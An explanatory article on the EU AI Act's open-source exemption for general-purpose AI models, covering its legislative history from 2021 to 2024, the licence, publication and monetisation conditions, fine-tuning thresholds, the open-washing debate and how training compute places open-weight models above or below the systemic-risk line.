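# Open-weight models and the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

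## How the exemption entered the law, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021. It came into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies directly in every member state. Most of its rules apply to uses of AI. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest product-safety duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free. Providers must document their models and disclose information about them. The open-source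 exemption lifts some of these duties for providers who release a model openly, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. The 2021 proposal contained neither the exemption nor the duties it lifts.

### Models, systems and openness

A model is the trained core of an AI product. Its developers choose an architecture, and training on data sets the model's parameters, or weights, which determine the output it computes from an input. A system is the model together with the software that runs it, feeds it data and lets people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs OpenAI's GPT models. The position paper *EU AI Act* (2022), from Microsoft's code-sharing platform GitHub, lists six layers of software that a working system needs, and the model is only one of them. Somebody who uploads a file of weights has therefore published a model without necessarily supplying a system,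 and much of the argument over open source was about whether the law should apply to that person.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a product or a paid interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data and code are public. The adopted Act has a stricter test for an open-source model, which must have a free and open-source licence, public weights, and public information on its architecture and usage.

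EU laws of this kind start with a proposal from the Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for the three institutions then meet in "trilogues" to agree on a text that Parliament and Council can both approve. Every draft has numbered articles, which are binding, and a preamble of recitals, which explain the articles and guide courts but are not binding by themselves. In its version of the AI Act, Parliament put its most generous language about open source in the recitals.

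### Open source in the first drafts

Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) points out in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* that the Commission's draft did not mention open source. The draft had little need to, because it regulated systems by their use and so did not cover a researcher who merely published a model. Recital 60 named suppliers of pre-trained models among the third parties who should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the makers of AI systems. GitHub took this as confirmation that such suppliers were not themselves putting a system on the market, though the recital supports that reading only by implication.

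The AI Act sorts AI by purpose, so models without a fixed purpose fit badly into it. In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, circulated draft rules for "general purpose AI systems". The definition of these systems included those released as open source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. That August, the American think tank Brookings (2022) published an early objection that the plan would create legal liability for open models and could further concentrate power over AI in large technology companies.

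GitHub's paper followed in October with five requests. The company wanted recitals stating that code and models which cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems. It wanted an assurance that platforms like GitHub are not "distributors", which would have protected its own business. It asked the Council to widen the research exclusion to cover sharing open-source code and models, and to delete a clause that applied the general-purpose rules to pre-trained models. It also asked for a carve-out for open source that nobody has yet put into service commercially or as part of a high-risk system, similar to the approach in the Commission's drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

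The Council adopted none of GitHub's requests in the articles of its final position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) still defined general-purpose systems as "including as open source software", still covered pre-trained models, and left the research exclusion as narrow as before. Under its Article 4b, general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted those requirements in a further act. Providers would have to keep technical documentation for ten years. They could avoid these obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, but only if they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Providers who learned of misuse would also have to take measures against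 it, which is difficult for those who have posted weights for anyone to download.

### Parliament's text of June 2023

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the debate moved to "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

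The amendments the European Parliament adopted were the first official position to give open source its own protection. Recital 12a exempted free and open-source "AI components" from the law unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. Under Recital 12b, developing such components collaboratively or posting them on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market, but charging for them or for technical support might. Recital 12c freed developers of these components from any duty to help downstream companies, but encouraged the developers to publish model cards, which are short standard documents describing what a model is and how it performs.

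Article 2(5e) turned the first of these recitals into binding law but added that the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". Article 28b imposed duties on every provider of a foundation model, expressly including those who released one under free and open-source licences. The exemption therefore protected only the less important components. The think tank Open Future had spotted the problem when Parliament's committees approved the text in May. In its *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller doubted that the exemption covered much beyond components "that are not functional in themselves". He also found a contradiction. Under Recital 12b, posting a model on a repository was not placing it on the market, so a volunteer who did so might owe nothing under Article 28b, which applied to models on the market or in service. But Article 28b expressly covered open-source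 releases, and a recital cannot override an article. Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, welcomed the recitals in *Grassroots innovation in open models* but also objected that the binding text left models out.

### The position paper of July 2023

On 26 July 2023, as the trilogues got under way, six organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint response to Parliament's text. They were not neutral, since four of them host or produce the material in question. GitHub and Hugging Face run the platforms on which developers share code and models. EleutherAI, a research lab that began as a volunteer group, trains and releases language models, and LAION, a non-profit, publishes datasets and models for images and text. The other two were Creative Commons, which writes the licences used for much of the web's free content,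 and Open Future.

They gave two reasons for protecting open development. The first was that outsiders can examine what they can download. Their best example was Lensa, a phone app that turned users' photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data LAION had published, so a reporter could search the data and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour. With a closed model, she could have shown the bias but not looked for its source. The example supports open data better than it supports open weights alone, since the weights would not have revealed the images.

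The second reason was competition. Training a large model is expensive, but once someone has released one, others can adapt it for a fraction of the cost. EleutherAI and its co-signatories pointed to BigScience, a year-long collaboration of over 1,200 researchers that trained the multilingual model BLOOM. They also cited a count of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, of which large technology companies owned only two. BigScience also shows a limit of collaboration, because the state paid for much of the hardware through a grant of time on a French public supercomputer.

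From these reasons the signatories drew five recommendations for the trilogue:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without saying what it covered.
2. Make clear that developing open-source components together, and posting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Create the AI Office that Parliament wanted, and have it work with open-source developers.
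4. Let the exemption for research and development cover limited testing in real-world conditions. Parliament had excluded such testing, which seemed to rule out the public demonstrations that researchers use to find faults. Parliament had its own reason: civil society groups feared that companies would run pilot projects on real people and call them research.
5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

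The fifth was the most important, and it rested on four objections to Article 28b. The first and largest was to the quality management system, a documented internal process for ensuring compliance. Such a process normally requires a final product and staff who know both the law and the technology, and a volunteer project has neither. Second, the signatories feared that providers would have to hire independent auditors. Third, when a group trains on borrowed machines, only the owner of the cluster can measure and log the computing resources used. Fourth, Parliament required providers to keep documentation for ten years, and it was unclear who would do this for a group with no legal existence. EleutherAI had been an informal group for nearly three years.

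Some of these objections are stronger than others. The one about auditors relies on a strained reading of the European Parliament's text, which referred to appropriate methods "such as with the involvement of independent experts" and so made outside experts one option among several. The text on quality management allowed providers to "experiment" in meeting the duty, and the energy rules would not have applied until technical standards existed. The ten-year rule had no such qualification, and the Council's draft contained a similar rule.

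The signatories did not ask lawmakers to drop Article 28b for open models. They sorted its duties into two tiers:

| Duty in Article 28b | Models it would bind under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks (2a) | All foundation models |
| Govern training data, including checks for bias (2b) | All foundation models |
| Write technical documentation and instructions (2e) | All foundation models |
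| For generative AI: disclosure to users, safeguards against illegal content, summary of copyrighted training data (4) | All generative models |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity (2c) | Commercially deployed, or above a threshold |
| Save energy and log resource use (2d) | Commercially deployed, or above a threshold |
| Run a quality management system (2f) | Commercially deployed, or above a threshold |
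| Register the model in an EU database (2g) | Commercially deployed, or above a threshold |
| Keep documentation for ten years (3) | Commercially deployed, or above a threshold |

The AI Office would set the threshold and revise it as the technology changed. Two of the signatories took care to rule out a broader reading. Open Future wrote in its notice of the paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption". Creative Commons, writing under the same title, also acknowledged that open-source AI can put harmful uses within reach of more people. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told VentureBeat that openness does not by itself guarantee responsible development, and that the aim was rules that do not preclude openness.

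Others thought even a limited exemption went too far. *AIA Trilogue Topics*, by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, argued that the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights through duties on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and that this protection may fail if makers of AI systems build on components that never had to meet those duties. The two-tier proposal addressed part of this concern by keeping risk assessment and data governance duties for every model. Parliament had already exempted components other than foundation models, and the proposal did not address the concern about those.

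### The negotiations of late 2023

By 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reported that the talks broke down on 10 November because larger member states wanted the tiered approach withdrawn. France and Germany led the resistance and argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. That day Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, put the chance of a law at between zero and 10%.

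On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with model cards as the main obligation and no sanctions at first, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. Parliament insisted on binding rules in the law itself, and Agence Europe judged in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* that a tiered compromise was becoming less likely. Both outlets described the three governments' proposal as a single light regime for all foundation models, with no special treatment for open ones.

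Mistral made the same argument. The Paris company, founded in April 2023, had released its first model under an open-source licence that September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to the programming language C in a statement that Willison (2023) preserved. He argued that the law bans malware written in C, not the language itself. The comparison has a weakness, because someone using C still has to write the malware, whereas a trained model may already have the skill that a misuser lacks.

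Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives the fullest account of Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had 22 employees, yet within little more than two months of its founding it had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been the French minister responsible for digital policy until 2022. As minister he had called for more regulation, but he now helped to start an open letter in which 150 companies attacked the Act. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Its lobbying papers argued for regulating applications rather than models, which became the German government's position.

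It is hard to deny that Mistral had some influence on both governments, because they cited the company. But the fact that their positions changed after the meetings does not prove that the meetings caused the change, and both governments had industrial reasons of their own. There is less evidence that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, including a €15 million investment, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats the suspicion but provides no document that confirms it.

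Another meeting on 27 November made no progress. The decisive session began on 6 December and ran through the night. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters on a document that circulated on the morning of 7 December. It would have kept free and open-source licences outside the Act unless, for example, the use was high-risk or banned. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, provisional terms from the same round required the Commission to keep a list of models posing systemic risk, and required providers of general-purpose AI to publish detailed summaries of their training content. The institutions announced a deal late on 8 December. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May.

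The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the binding duties for models that stayed in the law were far fewer than in Article 28b. Mensch afterwards called the Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. It is harder to establish who secured the open-source exemption, because the talks took place in private. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, an April 2025 letter from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, credits Parliament with adding an exemption for open-source AI. That is right for components, but it cannot fully explain the relief for general-purpose models, because Parliament's own text had excluded them from the exemption and their current relief emerged from the trilogue.

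### The five recommendations and the adopted Act

The Act partly met the call to define AI components. *Recital 103*, on the European Commission's official page, gives the term a broad meaning that covers an AI system's code, data and tools, and it expressly names general-purpose models. This settles much of what was vague in 2023. But the recital is part of the preamble, and none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 covers the term.

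The Act partly met the call to protect collaboration and public repositories. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, much as the document of 7 December did. Suppliers of open-source components also have no duty to cooperate with companies that use them to build high-risk systems. Neither rule covers general-purpose models. Lawmakers dropped the sentence in Recital 12b under which posting on a repository did not count as placing on the market, and Recital 97 now lists direct download as one way a provider places a model on the market. A provider who charges for a component loses the exemption, but posting it in a repository does not by itself count as making money from it.

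The request for an AI Office that works with open-source developers was mostly met. The office is part of the Commission, not the independent body that Parliament had proposed. An advisory forum includes companies, start-ups, civil society and academics, but reserves no seat for open-source developers.

The signatories did not get their main request, which was for the research exemption to cover real-world testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it repeats Parliament's restriction almost word for word, so testing in real-world conditions is not covered. The signatories did get the Council's separate exclusion for systems built solely for scientific research, which they also wanted and which Article 2(6) extends to models. Developers of certain high-risk systems may test in real conditions under a supervised permit scheme, but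 this does not provide the room for informal demonstrations that the signatories had in mind.

The Act makes duties for foundation models proportionate, as EleutherAI and its co-signatories had asked, but it draws the dividing line differently. It has a lighter tier for general-purpose models and a heavier one for those with systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 operations of training computation. The signatories had wanted commercial deployment to trigger the heavier duties as well, but the Act did not adopt this. It does not require model providers to have a quality management system, and it keeps a ten-year record-keeping rule only for the EU representatives whom foreign providers must appoint. Foreign providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to appoint one.

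Below the systemic-risk threshold, open developers got more than the signatories had requested. The paper would have kept technical documentation and risk assessment requirements for every foundation model, open or closed. The Act, as quoted on the Commission's Interoperable Europe portal, exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duties, and only providers of systemic-risk models must carry out risk assessments.

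## Which duties the exemption lifts and which models qualify

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four duties under Article 53(1) of the Act, and providers based outside the EU have a fifth under Article 54. The exemption lifts three of the five unless the model poses systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's published version of *Article 53* still has the exemption's original wording.

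| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk |
|---|---|
| 53(1)(a): keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results, for authorities that ask | Lifted |
| 53(1)(b): give companies that build the model into AI systems the information they need | Lifted |
| 53(1)(c): have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| 53(1)(d): publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template | Remains |
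| 54: appoint a representative in the EU (providers from outside the EU only) | Lifted |

The technical documentation includes the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative, a person or firm, to check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. A volunteer group in Canada would probably have to pay someone in Europe to do this work.

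*Recital 104*, on the European Commission's official page, explains why two duties remain. An open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether they respected copyright. EU law lets rightsholders opt out of having their works mined for data, and nobody can tell from a model's weights whether its developer honoured those opt-outs.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about lifting the duty to prepare a file for the AI Office. Users cannot learn the developer's test results or energy use from the weights either. They can run their own tests, but they cannot reconstruct the energy use. The AI Office can still request information from an exempt provider, who must cooperate but need not have prepared a file in advance.

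The separate exemption for AI systems in Article 2(12) lifts few duties, because it excludes the high-risk, prohibited and transparency categories, which contain nearly all the Act's duties for systems. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), called it "surprisingly limited". Someone who publishes an open-source model together with a chatbot built on it may skip the model's technical documentation, but must still ensure that users know they are talking to a machine.

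### Who needs the exemption

Only the provider of a general-purpose AI model needs the exemption, and the Act sets no numerical test for what counts as one. The Commission supplied a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For many language models, training computation is roughly

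C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and normally counts. One with 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 and normally does not, although it is more than twice as large. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it.

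The developer must also have placed the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading it to a public repository can be enough, and the provider is then the developer, not the platform. In a collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide posted on Hugging Face, treats the limits of "commercial activity" as an open question, but cites general EU product guidance that normally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. Models developed solely for scientific research are outside the Act. Some small developers therefore don't need the exemption, because they have none of the duties it lifts.

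### The conditions

A provider that needs the exemption must meet conditions on the model's licence, what is made public and monetisation. The Commission's guidelines explain each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The licence must grant four rights, and it fails if any one is missing:

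- Access: anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- Use: the provider will not charge for use or invoke intellectual property rights to restrict it.
- Modification: anyone may alter the model freely.
- Distribution: anyone may pass on the model or a modified version.

The licence may require users to credit the developer and share modified versions on the same or comparable terms. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires an additional licence above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

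The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use without any restrictions except those on credit and sharing terms. Paragraph 84 permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80, but the Commission gives no example of a clause that would qualify.

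The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, in a form that lets others work with the model. The usage information must include at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and should cover what a developer needs to build the model into a system. Much of this overlaps with the information that the exemption frees the provider from giving downstream companies. The provider does not have to publish the training data or training code.

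Finally, the provider must not monetise the model. Charging for it is the obvious case, but the Commission also counts:

- free use for academics combined with fees for companies;
- paid support without which the model does not work;
- hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

A free model can still qualify for the exemption if the company also sells optional services or a premium version with advanced features.

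The guidelines differ from Recital 103, which they are meant to explain, on two points. They are more generous about paid services, since the recital treats technical support and other paid services related to a component as monetisation, with no exception for optional ones. The recital, as shown on the European Commission's page, lets providers use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, whereas the stricter guidelines accept only security. Neither text counts sales between microenterprises as monetisation.

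### Three licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT, standard permissive licences common in software, grant all four rights and require little more than credit and a copy of the licence. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says both should qualify and gives OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a partly exempt model.

Meta's Llama licence does not meet the exemption's conditions, although Meta has long described the models as open source. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission gives this kind of restriction as an example of a disqualifying term. It affects only a handful of companies, but the licence must give everyone the four rights. For the models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that process images as well as text,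 Meta also withholds the licence from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. That is hard to reconcile with a right of access for anyone interested.

Meta may still be the provider of those models in Europe despite the EU exclusion. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out a model's distribution and use on the EU market, a company that brings the model in as part of its own product becomes the provider instead. Meta's exclusion is probably not as unequivocal as the Commission requires, because it bars European developers but still lets Europeans use products that contain the models.

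BLOOM, the BigScience model that the 2023 position paper cited as a success of open collaboration, is harder to classify. Anyone, including companies, can use it for free, but its licence forbids certain uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model must impose the same restrictions.

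The ban on predicting crime fits the Commission's safety exception well, because it protects fundamental rights in a defined field. The medical and disclosure clauses are harder to defend as proportionate, because the first also covers harmless advice and the second applies to every subject. The duty to pass on the restrictions is also a problem, because under the guidelines, people should generally be able to redistribute modified versions on their own terms. BLOOM could qualify on a generous reading of the exception, but its provider cannot count on that. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply.

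Similar questions arise for many popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, which would probably meet the exemption's licence condition. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, a group that includes Llama's licence and ones like BLOOM's. Fifteen per cent had no explicit licence, so they cannot meet the condition.

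Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0, but Alibaba has also published a usage policy outside the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that the broad rights in such a licence often override a separate usage policy. If they are right, the policy should not disqualify Alibaba from the exemption, because it does not legally restrict anyone. They also point out that the established definition of open source forbids discrimination between fields of use. The Commission could therefore treat a licence with a safety clause as open source even though the Open Source Initiative would not.

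Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that wrongly relies on the exemption up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that asks for documentation and is told that the model is exempt could use this channel to have the licence examined.

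### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

People who download a model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Commission considers them providers of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

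For the model with 1.7 billion parameters described above, the original training took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^23. Someone would have to train it on another 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the threshold.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk becomes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the same model, that is only about 3.3 trillion tokens. The exemption could make such missing figures more common, because open-source providers do not have to write the technical documentation that covers computing resources.

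A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the new training data, and can also claim the exemption by releasing the modified model openly. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to exceed the threshold.

The rule's weakness is that the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't measure the effect of the change. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that removing a model's safety features takes far fewer resources than training the model. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat someone who made a drastic change with little computation as a provider, but the guidelines give no example of this.

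### The dispute over open-washing

Critics of the Act's definition worry about "open-washing", in which a company takes credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to examine or rebuild its model. Under the Act, such a company would also get legal relief. The Lensa case supports their concern, because the reporter needed the training data as well as the weights.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) warn that companies could use the exemption anti-competitively while keeping key details secret. They acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of companies exploiting the Act this way, and they argue partly from analogies, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to continue whaling.

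The critics can also point to the EU's other laws. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024) compares the definitions. Those in the Cyber Resilience Act, the Product Liability Directive and the Interoperable Europe Act all refer to the availability of source code, but the AI Act's does not. A model has no exact equivalent of source code, but the training code and data come closest, and the AI Act requires neither.

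The main argument against a stricter definition is that hardly anyone would qualify for the exemption. De Gregorio describes a dilemma. If open source requires the release of training data, most open-weight models, including those of Mistral and DeepSeek, lose the exemption, and their developers may stop releasing them. If releasing the weights is enough, capable and risky models may escape scrutiny.

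Both halves of this dilemma are overstated. The duties for systemic-risk models depend on a model's capabilities and not on its licence, so lacking the exemption would not trigger them, contrary to what De Gregorio writes. The provider of an ordinary model without the exemption would only have to write the documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. A loose definition would not exempt the most dangerous models either, because systemic-risk models cannot have the exemption.

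Requiring developers to release training data also raises a practical problem, because training sets often contain copyrighted works and personal information that the developer may have no right to publish. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI allows for this. It requires the training code and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the release of data that the developer cannot lawfully share. De Gregorio therefore reads the definition too strictly in saying that it requires the data itself. The Act could have adopted a compromise similar to the Initiative's.

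Defenders of the Act can reply that the training-data summary, which every provider must publish, already partly serves this purpose. It helps rightsholders find out what kinds of sources a developer used, but it does not let anyone search the data, as the reporter did with Lensa, or retrain the model.

How much this matters depends on what the exemption is for. Recital 102 justifies it on the grounds that open models help research and innovation and are transparent. The definition serves research and innovation well, because weights and a free licence are enough for most people who want to build on a model. The critics are right that it serves transparency only in part.

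### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

The first large study of how developers have responded is *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a November 2026 paper from the University of Passau. It covers public models, datasets and demo applications posted on Hugging Face up to 2 September, a month after fines became possible. The team searched about 4.2 million repository cards, where owners describe what they have posted, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Two researchers then read and sorted every match by hand, agreeing 96% of the time.

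Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way, and 1,012 of these were for models. About four in five contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, some of which only told users that they were responsible for following the law. Nine contained claims that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner had mistaken the Commission's 10^23 rule of thumb for a threshold in the Act itself. Users alleged violations in 15 discussion threads, but one user had opened ten of them.

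Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some owners may be silent because they are relying on the open-source exemption. They doubt that all of these owners qualify, because earlier research found that many models on the platform had no card and only 37.8% declared a licence in machine-readable form. But the researchers did not ask owners why they wrote nothing, and the exemption does not require anyone to mention it.

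The lack of any mention of the Act on a card also doesn't show that its owner is breaking the law. The search would have missed a copyright policy or training-data summary that didn't name the Act or that was on the provider's own website. It also left out text in other languages and repositories that restrict access. Most importantly, the 4.2 million cards include datasets, applications, narrow models and small fine-tunes, whose owners mostly have no duties under Article 53. A better measure would start with the models above 10^23 FLOP and check whether each has the policy and the summary, which are required even under the exemption.

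## Open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold

A general-purpose model loses every open-source exemption once the Act classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider then has the three duties that the exemption would have lifted, plus four more under Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Article 55 duties apply to open-source models too. These duties are harder to meet after the weights are published, because several are designed for a provider that still controls the model.

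### How the Act classifies a model

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

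Annex XIII lists what the Commission should weigh when it designates a model, including training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered as users. Companies that sell access to closed models know how many customers they have, but people who download weights often don't register with anyone, so a very popular open-weight model might never have that many registered users.

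*Article 52* of the AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. An open-weight developer may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has any weights to publish.

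The provider can argue in the same notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Benchmark results can help if they show that the model is well behind the leading models. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep managing. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

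The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as the field advances. A provider whose new model is above the threshold but a generation behind the most advanced models has a reasonable case for an exception. If the Commission has designated a model using Annex XIII, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

### Which open-weight models are above the line

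Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Act counts operations performed, so for these models P in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D has to be the number of parameters used per token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
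| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 90 billion (assumed) | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 8.4 × 10^24 (rough estimate) | Too close to call |

Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are older models, but they show how much architecture affects training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and counting all of them would wrongly put its training compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above Llama 3.1's.

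The estimate for Kimi K3 is much less certain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters in total. The table assumes that Moonshot, its Chinese developer, kept the proportions of its 2025 model Kimi K2, which used 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, and trained K3 on as much text. With those proportions, K3 would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 18.5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and adding 30% to the table's estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

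The formula also leaves out computation that the Commission counts. Providers must include later training, such as fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate synthetic training data that they keep private, even for samples they discard. If they start from existing weights, they must add the computation that produced them. They may exclude computation for evaluations, failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data.

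DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model built on V3. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, left open whether the systemic-risk duties would apply to R1. Under the rules above, V3's computation counts towards R1's total, but the additional training would have had to use about twice as much computation as V3 did for the total to reach 10^25. The presumption therefore probably does not cover R1, although the Commission could still designate it.

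### The four duties and what the provider can still control

*Article 55* requires providers of systemic-risk models to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

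The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

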